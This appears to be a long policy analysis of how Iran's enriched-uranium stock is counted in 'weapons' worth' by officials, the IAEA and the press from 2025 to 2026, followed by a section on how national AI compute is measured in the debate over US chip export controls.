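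This is Witkoff's version of a private meeting, and he heard a boast. Negotiators who recite the size of a stockpile may be threatening to use it, or they may be naming the value of what they could give up. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Araghchi later confirmed Iran had offered to dilute the 60 percent uranium, which fits the second reading at least as well as the first.

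At 41.7 kg each, 460 kg makes 11.0 SQs, so the count matches the IAEA's unit. Iran almost certainly did not gain two bombs' worth between the wars, though anyone who remembered Netanyahu's nine could have concluded that it had. Of the difference, 0.8 comes from Netanyahu's rounding and another 0.8 from production between mid-May and 13 June 2025. The rest is the gap between Witkoff's 460 kg and the IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kg, which nobody outside Iran could resolve once inspectors could no longer verify the stock. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified on 18 March 2026 that Iran had made no effort since the 2025 strikes to rebuild its enrichment capability.

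Witkoff made a much larger mistake about Iran's 20 percent enriched uranium, which he did not convert into a number of bombs. He said Iran had 1,000 kg of it, while the IAEA's figure was 184.1 kg. The extra 816 kg would contain 163 kg of uranium-235, which is 2.2 SQs at the LEU value and 6.5 at the HEU value. His number is closer to the 839 kg that Iran held in October 2024, before it enriched most of that stock to 60 percent. If he was using an old figure, he counted much of the same uranium twice.

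Converting to weapons' worth would have helped him in another case. Davenport, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, examined his briefings to reporters and found that he treated the fuel at Tehran's research reactor as a hidden stockpile because Iran kept seven to eight years' supply there. The IAEA had listed that fuel openly. It contained 45.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, or about 9 kg of uranium-235, just over a third of an SQ even at the HEU value.

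### What officials said about a weapon

The statements about weaponization from the same period conflict far more than the counts do. Davenport quotes or describes the statements from US agencies and those from March 2026. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* gives the IAEA's wording from May 2025.

| Date | Speaker | Statement about a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" |
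| 31 May 2025 | IAEA | "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear program |
| 13 June 2025 | Netanyahu | Iran has recently taken steps to weaponize its uranium |
| 2 March 2026 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | No sign of a "structured nuclear weapons program" |
| 3 March 2026 | Witkoff | Iran has "tested around weapons" since 2003 |
| 4 March 2026 | Trump | Iran would have had a weapon if the United States had not attacked within two weeks |
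| March 2026 | US intelligence agencies | No indication that Iran had decided to build a weapon |

Netanyahu's claim and the American assessment of March 2025 are closer than they look. The US agencies added that pressure had "probably built" on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to restart the suspended weapons program. According to Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst on Iran, American and Israeli intelligence had seen that from about March 2024 Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modeling, metallurgy and other research that could help with a weapon. US officials said the research could "shrink the knowledge gap" but did not amount to a renewed weapons program. Because of it, the agencies had by July dropped their earlier assurance about weapons work. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began looking into a cruder device that it could build faster. The two governments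 thus agreed that some work was going on and that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, but they differed over how long it was safe to wait.

The IAEA's phrase comes from a special report that its board requested in November 2024. The agency concluded that three sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It reported no credible sign of a current secret program. The agency issued the special report on 31 May 2025, the same day as the quarterly report with the 408.6 kg of uranium, nearly ten weapons' worth.

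The second finding is weaker evidence than the first. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) points out that the IAEA has a mandate to check nuclear material but no routine mandate to investigate warheads, missiles or military plans. Its inspectors could therefore weigh uranium far more reliably than they could rule out work on a weapon.

Trump's figure of two weeks is similar to the breakout times American officials gave in 2024 and 2025. Those estimates covered only the time needed to enrich uranium for a first bomb, and they assumed working centrifuges. But by March 2026 Gabbard was describing the enrichment program as "obliterated". Witkoff's claim of testing since 2003 also goes well beyond the evidence. The 2007 US estimate found that Iran had halted its organized weapons program in 2003, and in 2015 the IAEA found no credible evidence of weapons-related work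 after 2009. The research Brewer describes began about 15 years later.

### Whether the stock itself was the danger

The case for attacking could rest on Netanyahu's 2012 argument that outsiders can track Iran's uranium better than its work on a weapon, so it did not require proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Levite and Dalton, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, agree that the uranium is easier to track, and add that leaders have good reason to lie about their intentions. The decision to build a bomb may therefore be what other governments are most likely to miss, which makes it risky to wait for evidence of it.

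The size of the stock also matters in this argument. A state with material for ten bombs can lose some of it, test one device and still have an arsenal. In 2012, Graham Allison had expected Iran to want this. Iran also had no convincing civilian use for the uranium. Grossi said Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching to 60 percent.

The main objection is that a weapon requires much more than uranium. Levite and Dalton consider a state to be on the threshold of having nuclear weapons when it could acquire a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They list five things it needs to reach that point: the fissile material, the means to make a warhead, something to deliver it, a military organization able to handle it, and a political strategy for taking advantage of being close to a weapon while holding back. An SQ count measures only the fissile material.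 Levite and Dalton understand why analysts rely on it but warn that it can produce "very misleading assessments". Once a state has the material for one bomb, more uranium does little to speed up the other four.

The outcome of the June 2025 strikes is a problem for those who see the stock of uranium as the danger. The strikes severely set back Iran's enrichment program, but Brewer reports that they did not eliminate the 60 percent uranium, which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. By the count alone, the first attack had achieved almost nothing, and Witkoff's 11 was higher than Netanyahu's nine. Supporters of the attack can reasonably answer that it greatly lengthened the time Iran would need to use the uranium, but that answer relies on time and equipment, which the count leaves out.

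Much of the disagreement is about how early other governments would notice a decision by Iran to build a weapon. Brewer thinks Israel probably had good enough intelligence to expect to learn of such a decision before Iran could assemble one. If so, Israel could have waited longer. The same confidence also made an attack less risky, since Iran was unlikely to finish a bomb before Israeli aircraft arrived. But Israel's intelligence had failed in October 2023, and its government might reasonably have chosen not to depend on it again.

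Iran had given its own answer ten days before the first attack, in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The note said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60 percent, and that both the enrichment and the stock were "fully under the Agency's monitoring and verification". The IAEA had found no diversion of material to military use. Iran also cited a religious decree by Khamenei against nuclear weapons, and complained that Grossi was exaggerating the issues in media interviews. On limiting the stock, Iran said that it had agreed to an initiative by Grossi on HEU in 2024, but that the board then obstructed the initiative by passing a resolution against Iran.

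Levite and Dalton largely support Iran's legal point. The treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them but does not define those words, and it sets no limit on how much uranium a state may enrich or to what level. The negotiators knew this, and many governments would give up nuclear weapons only if they could keep the option of making them in an emergency. Iran was also mostly right about inspection of the 60 percent stock, which IAEA inspectors had verified.

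But a lawful stock can still be dangerous, and inspectors can report a diversion without being able to stop it. Iran's wider claim to have declared everything was also much weaker than its claim about the 60 percent stock, given what the IAEA had concluded about the undeclared sites. Levite and Dalton add that a state can use the IAEA to document, officially and credibly, how much material it has accumulated. The quantities that Iran cited as proof of openness also made its nuclear option believable, and Netanyahu used them to claim that Iran had enough uranium for nine weapons.

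### Whether being close to a bomb protected Iran

Researchers disagree about whether the ability to build a bomb quickly protects a state that has not built one. As Brewer recounts, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with some of this capability were less likely to become targets in disputes, while Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argue that it raises the risk of pressure and preventive action. Brewer examines the question through Iran's conflict with Israel and the United States, mainly between October 2023 and January 2025.

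At first Iran's leaders seem to have thought that their position worked. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said, "I think we have achieved such deterrence", and added that Iran had broken no rules to get it. The United States avoided censuring Iran at the IAEA board in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would expand its program in response. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran was expecting retaliation, the officer responsible for guarding its nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel's response that month was limited.

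Over the following months Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October it destroyed Iran's best air defenses and much of its missile production. Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats in public that autumn, although the danger of an attack had grown. Brewer infers that they had come to think such threats invited an attack. But Iran continued the quiet weapons research, which Israel detected and which became a key reason for the attack in June. Brewer concludes that "more nuclear capability correlated with less security".

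Iran had 4.4 SQs of 60 percent uranium when Israel spared its enrichment plants in October 2024, and 10.6 when Israel bombed them in June 2025. This correlation fits the idea that the growing stock provoked the attack, but it comes from one country in a period when much else changed. Brewer gives more weight to Washington's position. The Biden administration had urged Israel to leave the nuclear sites alone, while the Trump administration was willing to let it strike. Israel also feared that Iran would soon mass-produce missiles, and it had less reason to fear retaliation once Hezbollah was weak.

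Iran crossed Netanyahu's red line more than three years before the attack, which is further evidence against a simple link between the amount of uranium and the decision to attack. Its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium passed the 2012 limit, equivalent to about 162 kg of uranium, in the winter of 2021–22. Levite and Dalton note that Israel held back long after Iran had enriched uranium beyond 20 percent, and attacked only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving past the threshold toward a weapon.

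The two accounts give different reasons for Iran's failure. Brewer thinks an advanced program and weak conventional defenses together made Iran a tempting target. He draws on the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who argues that a state very close to a bomb can credibly threaten to build one but struggles to convince others that it won't. By that argument, a stock of ten weapons' worth made Iran's threats more credible and its assurances less so. Levite and Dalton put more emphasis on movement beyond the threshold and consider it debatable whether Iran would have stopped at the threshold if nobody had attacked. They also think Iran's leaders could reasonably draw the opposite lesson from Brewer's, that their mistake was to stop short of a bomb, since North Korea has one and has fared better.

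### Evidence that the count changed minds

Netanyahu and Witkoff stated their counts publicly after the bombing had started, so the counts could help justify the attacks but could not have built public support beforehand. Earlier reports of "ten weapons" may have built that support, and research on media coverage of Iran offers some indirect evidence.

*Media coverage of Iran's nuclear program* (Siegel and Barforoush, 2013), written for the University of Maryland, is the most detailed study. It examined six American and British newspapers in four three-week periods between September 2009 and October 2012. The sample contained more than 1,200 articles, according to *New Study Examines Media Coverage of Iranian Nuclear Program* (Wide Asleep in America, 2013). Most of the sources were government officials. Forty percent of the articles dealt mainly with politics and diplomacy, and that share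 rose from 35 percent in the first period to 49 percent in the last. Descriptions of what Iran could do were often imprecise. Some newspapers, for example, wrote of a "nuclear weapons capability" without explaining what it included.

The last period included Netanyahu's red-line speech. Siegel and Barforoush found that most of the coverage discussed his dispute with President Obama and the American election, and little of it examined his assessment of Iran's capabilities. According to a Financial Times article they quote, his estimate would dampen speculation about an Israeli strike before the November election because it placed the critical point in 2013.

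Media Matters' *Broadcast News Networks Misrepresent Intelligence On Iranian Nuclear Issues* (2012) reviewed transcripts of the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news from 8 November 2011 to 31 March 2012 and concluded that the networks misrepresented what intelligence agencies had found. Media Matters campaigns against what it regards as conservative misinformation, so it is not a neutral judge, but its complaint resembles the Maryland finding that newspapers often blurred the difference between capability and intention.

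Siegel and Barforoush connect the coverage to public opinion through a poll from March 2012, nine years before Iran had any 60 percent uranium to count. It found that 58 percent of Americans believed Iran had decided to build nuclear weapons and was actively working on them, which was not the view of US intelligence. Siegel and Barforoush think this "most likely" reflects how often newspapers left official claims unquestioned. That is plausible, but they did not compare people who had read different coverage, and Americans already had a very unfavorable opinion of Iran. Despite the widespread belief that Iran was building a bomb, only 25 percent favored an Israeli attack, while 74 percent wanted the United States to work through the UN Security Council.

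Both studies analyze what news organizations published or broadcast, so neither measures how audiences react to "ten bombs" compared with "409 kg". Testing that would take an experiment in which randomly chosen groups read the same article with the stock described in kilograms, in weapons' worth or as a breakout time. Researchers would then ask the readers whether Iran already had a bomb, how soon it could have one, and whether an attack would be justified. Another version of the article could add that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, to test whether this changed the effect of the number.

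The evidence that the size of the stock mattered to governments is somewhat better. Between January and March 2024 Iran slightly reduced its 60 percent stock for the first time, after Western officials warned it privately that the growing amount was a serious concern. Brewer notes that the reduction did not change Iran's breakout time. Both sides apparently treated the quantity as a political signal, though his account does not show whether the officials were thinking in kilograms or in bombs.

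There is less evidence about Trump's decision in 2026. Davenport thinks Trump had probably chosen war by the end of the third round of talks, and that what Witkoff and Kushner told him added to his impatience. Witkoff may well have told him about the 11 bombs. But the misunderstandings Davenport identifies mostly concern the research reactor, the level of enrichment Iran wanted to keep, and its refusal of free nuclear fuel. Any of these could have persuaded Trump that Iran was not negotiating seriously.

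## The count after inspectors lost access

Nearly every count of Iran's potential bombs since June 2025 starts from 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, or 10.6 SQs. The IAEA first published this figure on 3 September 2025, as an estimate for 13 June, the day Israel attacked. It gave the same figure in June 2026, after a second and larger round of attacks. The figure has stayed the same because IAEA inspectors have not seen the uranium since June 2025.

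### An estimate for a single day

The IAEA had reported 408.6 kg for 17 May 2025, and it added 32.3 kg for the next four weeks, bringing the total to 440.9 kg on 13 June. It based this figure on information from Iran, its own inspections up to 12 June, and the plants' past output. Inspectors had visited the only two plants making 60 percent uranium, Fordow on 10 June and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. In a November 2025 footnote, the IAEA said it had verified 432.9 kg of the total. The other 8 kg was about a week's production, or a fifth of an SQ. The count for 13 June was therefore 10.4 SQ on verified material alone and 10.6 SQ with the estimated 8 kg included.

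The figure began to go out of date the same day. Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded plant. Iran has not told the IAEA what became of the uranium, and by September 2025 the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of the location and amount of declared material. Returning inspectors would have to find the stock and measure it again instead of just checking what had changed since their last visit.

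The table shows what the IAEA could still establish at the time of each report. The first four rows come from the reports themselves. The September 2026 row draws on a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) and on remarks by Grossi quoted in The Jerusalem Post (2026). The last row draws on Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

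| IAEA report | What the IAEA could establish about the stock | Time without verification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | Unable to quantify it "with the same confidence and accuracy as before", or to locate it | over two and a half months |
| 12 November 2025 | Continuity of knowledge lost for material at the bombed plants | five months |
| 27 February 2026 | No information on its "current size, composition or whereabouts" | over eight months |
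| 4 June 2026 | The same, with access only to the Bushehr power station | nearly a year |
| September 2026 | No access to any nuclear facility that quarter | over a year |
| 13 November 2026 | Still asking Iran to account for the uranium | 17 months |

In November 2025 the IAEA's board asked for the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA answered in February 2026 that it could provide none of this information, and said so again in June in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

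These unknowns make the figure of ten SQs very uncertain. A Reuters report from February 2026, carried by ThePrint, said the IAEA and Western governments believed the bulk of the 60 percent uranium was intact. "Bulk" could mean anything over half, which is about five to ten and a half SQs. The count could also barely change while the danger grew. Suppose Iran had secretly enriched the whole stock to 90 percent and left a tenth of the uranium-235 behind, the loss Albright and Burkhard assumed in 2022. The product would contain about 9.5 SQs, slightly fewer than before, but Iran would be much closer to a weapon. There is no public evidence that it has done this.

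Outsiders know more about where the uranium is than the IAEA's formal wording suggests. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most enriched material was there. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) complained that Grossi had given interviewers far more detail about locations than the IAEA had given its member states. It also listed other places where some of the uranium might be buried, including Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz, and a nearby site called Pickaxe Mountain.

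The newest and most confident claim came on 6 December 2026, when i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026) reported the agency's director as saying that the United States knows exactly where the enriched uranium is. That may be true, but the United States could know which tunnel holds the uranium without knowing how much is inside. It also has good reason to make Iran think it is watching, because the two countries are in conflict. The US government had recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. The offer covers the whole program, so it doesn't contradict the CIA, but it suggests that the United States still has large gaps in its knowledge.

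### "Maintains"

On the day of the IAEA's November 2026 report, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that, according to the IAEA, Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg. It cited an interview Grossi had given the year before for the claim that the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as 10 bombs if it decided to.

The same news agency had been more exact at first. *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025) reported "an estimated 440.9 kilograms as of June 13". Fourteen months later, the agency had dropped both "estimated" and the date, and it described the stock in the present tense. The Reuters report in ThePrint used the past tense and said when, stating that Iran "had" 440.9 kg before the 2025 attacks, enough for 10 weapons if enriched further, "according to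 an IAEA yardstick". "Yardstick" also describes the SQ more fairly than "IAEA calculations", which another Reuters report credited in the same month.

Elsewhere in the article, the Associated Press reported that the IAEA had been unable to verify the stockpile since the June bombing, and repeated Grossi's caution that the number does not mean Iran has a weapon. A careful reader could work out that the 440.9 kg figure was 17 months old. But someone who read only the sentence with the number would think the IAEA was vouching for a stock it could still inspect. The word "maintains" also implies that Iran can get at the uranium, which is uncertain if some of it lies under collapsed tunnels.

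Officials used the number in the same way. In September 2026 Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, called the 440 kg "equivalent to more than 10 nuclear devices", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*. The newspaper's headline emphasized tonnes, but converting to SQs helps here because tonnage alone draws attention to the wrong material. In June 2025 Iran held just over nine tonnes of enriched uranium as hexafluoride, measured as uranium mass. If each part was at the top of its enrichment range, and everything below 60 percent counts as LEU, the total was 15.7 SQs. The 60 percent uranium made up a twentieth of the weight but two-thirds of the SQs.

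### One SQ a month

In this period, the IAEA used the SQ in its dealings with Iran to judge how late inspections were. In a letter of 30 July 2025, it reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one SQ of HEU within one month. Inspectors had last visited the plants that made the 60 percent uranium seven weeks earlier, so verification was overdue.

This argument holds as long as Iran has at least one SQ, however many more it has. A stock of 42 kg would have become overdue for verification on the same day as a stock of 440.9 kg. The IAEA bases the deadline on the first weapon's worth because one is enough to matter. By 13 November 2026 the information was 17 times as old as the goal allows. Journalists who divided the stock by the SQ to get ten bombs could also have used the SQ to tell readers how out of date that figure was.

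The IAEA describes goals like this one as performance targets for its own work. Missing one means that the agency can no longer give assurance that Iran hasn't diverted anything, not that Iran has done so. The agency warned that this risk grows the longer inspectors lack access.

Iran caused only part of the delay. The IAEA stopped its inspections in June 2025 because of the bombing, with Iran's agreement, and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. In August it proposed to consider inspections of undamaged plants case by case. It also proposed to report on the damaged plants within a month of a new arrangement, after which the two sides would negotiate over access. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the board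 passed its resolution demanding more information. Even so, by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

Iran argued in February that the attacks and the continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA replied that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr. According to the IAEA's November 2026 report, Iran still said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites.

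Iran's argument is reasonable when applied to sending people into bombed tunnels. It is a weaker reason for withholding a written report on the uranium, because Iran could prepare one without any visit. Iran would probably reply that such a report would reveal targets to its enemies. It raised a related worry in a letter that asked the IAEA to keep information on the nuclear program confidential and mentioned the American reward. The treaty makes no exception for this worry, but the worry helps explain why a government that once cited its openness about the stock now says nothing about it.

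By June 2026 the IAEA had dropped the one-SQ goal from its report and wrote only that verification was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". In November the Associated Press mentioned that inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but didn't connect that interval to a weapon's worth. Governments had turned to other means of pressure, and in September France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States asked the board to report Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council, a step it had put off since June 2025. The same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA took a softer line that month and asked for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

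### Ten weapons' worth without a known plant

Until June 2025, the SQ count and breakout time both indicated danger. Iran had ten SQs of 60 percent uranium and, by US estimates, a breakout time of probably less than a week. The two measures diverged after the attacks, which damaged the centrifuges much more than the uranium.

Before the attacks, Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three working enrichment plants. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the main plant at Natanz had suffered extensive damage, with signs of direct hits on its underground halls. The pilot plant next to it had lost its entire above-ground part, and the IAEA expected "very significant damage" at Fordow. The attacks also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made or tested centrifuge parts. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*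 (2025) reports the Institute's conclusion that the strikes had left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the bombed plants. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have also said the country is no longer enriching uranium.

After the bombing, Iran had lost every enrichment plant that inspectors had ever visited, and analysts could no longer calculate a breakout time from the known centrifuges, however much uranium Iran had. The number of weapons' worth did not change, so a newspaper that published only that number would not have shown the loss.

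Some wording from before inspectors lost access also stayed in use. In August 2024 the Associated Press described the 60 percent stock as a short technical step from weapon-grade, and in November 2026 it used almost the same words. The step still requires little enrichment work. In 2024 Iran could also have taken it quickly, because it had thousands of centrifuges running, but by 2026 nobody outside Iran could say how long it would take.

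Analysts who emphasize that Iran could use its 60 percent uranium directly in a weapon would give less weight to the loss of the plants, because that route requires no centrifuges. The loss matters more if Iran would rather have weapon-grade uranium, as Albright and Burkhard think, because it cannot make that without centrifuges.

### The Isfahan plant and the uncounted centrifuges

Breakout estimates after June 2025 can cover only known enrichment plants and material. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, Iran told the IAEA that it "intends to establish" a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

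The plant may be in the same tunnels as much of the uranium. Diplomats have told Reuters they believe it is, although a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it there and describes the complex as heavily damaged. According to the Reuters report in ThePrint, however, the tunnels holding the uranium appear to have escaped destruction. Iran said in February 2026 that both the plant and the tunnels had been attacked, which is consistent with their being in one place but does not prove it.

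Iran's wording suggests the plant was not yet operating. If it was an empty hall in June 2025, it adds little to what Iran can do now. If Iran had already installed centrifuges there and they survived, it could have the uranium stock and the means to enrich it in the same place, and its breakout time might again be short. Most of the enrichment work on the 60 percent uranium is already done, so even a plant much smaller than Natanz would matter.

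Iran could settle part of this question without letting inspectors into a tunnel. On 18 February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the plant's design information at another location, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. Iran had still not shown the agency the plans by November, when the IAEA wrote that it was "increasingly concerned". The danger of visiting a bombed site does not explain the delay, because inspectors could see the plans elsewhere, but the delay is not evidence that the plant is working.

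Hidden centrifuges are a bigger gap in the record than the missing uranium. The IAEA knew almost exactly how much 60 percent uranium Iran had on 13 June 2025, and could rebuild its account if Iran let inspectors measure the material. It has no comparable starting point for centrifuges. Iran ended the agency's access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021 and had the agency's monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. The IAEA has concluded that it cannot restore its knowledge of how many Iran made. Iran could have put some of them into storage before the war, and a count of the machines in bombed plants would not include them.

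The signs of rebuilding are ambiguous. A satellite photograph from 30 January 2026 shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. The IAEA saw activity at both Natanz and Fordow that winter but could not tell what it was for. The Institute considers Pickaxe Mountain a possible site for making centrifuges again, or even for enrichment. But Gabbard testified in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild.

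American negotiators still treat that capability as something Iran has to give up. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war. Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, notes that it was unclear exactly what Vance meant. Without a count of Iran's surviving centrifuges, the two sides would also lack an agreed baseline for measuring a reduction.

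## How a state's AI compute is counted in the debate over chip exports

No inspectors count a country's AI chips, so outsiders estimate how much AI compute China or the United States has from company accounts, customs records and satellite photographs. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, chiefly those of the American company Nvidia, and people who debate how strict the limits should be often base their arguments on estimates of the American lead. They measure the lead in chips, H100-equivalents, share of world capacity or megawatts of data-center power. Unlike the SQ, which corresponds to a possible first bomb, none of these units corresponds to a particular thing a state could do with its chips.

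### Four units for the same hardware

A count of chips is the easiest figure to understand, but it gives old and new chips equal weight. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute in those shipments doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

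The H100-equivalent corrects for such differences by comparing every chip with Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the comparison on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations, simple calculations on numbers eight binary digits long. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion of them a second. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 can perform about 2.5 times as many, so each counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, counts as 0.76. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

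Peak speed comes from a specification sheet, and chips in use rarely reach it. The software for Chinese chips is bug-prone and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so the figure of 0.76 for the 910C is probably too high. The unit can also understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under American limits, and its peak speed is only about 15 percent of an H100's. But it has more and faster memory than an H100, which makes it better at running finished models than its peak speed suggests.

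In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also takes account of memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports growth in sales instead, with the compute of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A journalist could therefore cite good data for saying that the world's AI capacity doubles every five and a half months or every nine. The faster rate matters more for a country that cannot buy the newest chips, because it would fall behind in running agents faster than its H100-equivalents showed.

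A share of world capacity is the simplest way to compare countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A country's share can fall even while its compute grows quickly. If China doubled its stock in a year when the world total grew 2.6-fold, its share would drop from 10 percent to less than 8. These shares are based on where chips are, which is easily confused with who owns them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, close to the American share by location, but some of their data centers are abroad.

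Megawatts measure the electricity a data center can supply to its computers. Analysts like this unit because they can estimate it from outside, but it doesn't show how much computing each megawatt supports. China also looks stronger when compute is counted in megawatts than in the other units. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast Chinese expansion of power generation that could help the country narrow the gap with the United States. However, Huawei's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, which offsets some of that advantage.

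### What the 7 percent compares

A comparison that Epoch AI published in November 2026 uses all of these units except the share of world capacity. It covers Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent as much AI compute as Colossus 2.

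Cottier and Bye started with satellite photographs. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the building can use. Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computers. They left out a third part of the campus because its roofs had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. Moving fans and water vapor above the towers showed that three of the four buildings were running.

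No photograph shows which chips are inside Horinger. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales about four months before each building opened. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so Horinger could have between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's compute, even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact.

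Horinger would look much closer to Colossus 2 if chips were counted instead of compute. Colossus 2 has fourteen times Horinger's compute, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If it used only B200 and B300 chips, it would need around 450,000 of them, and Horinger's 113,000 chips would be about a quarter of that number.

Horinger's growth looks different when measured in power rather than compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the site at 170 megawatts, well below 286, because one building had not opened and only about 76 percent of the area's racks were reportedly in use. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to bring the site to 216 megawatts and 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. A fifth, due in early 2028, would increase power by 62 percent but compute by only 36 percent.

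The 7 percent figure compares two data centers, but readers could easily take it for a comparison of two countries. China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, based on their shares of world compute. Comparing sites is still useful for judging who can train the largest models, because that work usually needs many chips in one place. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

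### The country limits of January 2025

The US government came closest to adopting a public unit for national compute in the last week of the Biden administration. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes it as a way to regulate the worldwide spread of AI models and large clusters of chips. The rule set no limit for the United States and 18 close allies, and almost entirely shut out China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, could each import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million from 2025 through 2027.

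BIS had adopted that measure for single chips in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,980 × 8 = about 15,800.

An H100 performs half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8 bits, but the numbers are twice as long, so its score is the same. BIS multiplies speed by the length of the numbers so that a company cannot change a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter or longer ones. For national limits, BIS added up the scores of all the chips. Each country's limit was 790 million over three years, and an H100 scores 15,800, so a country could buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents in that time.

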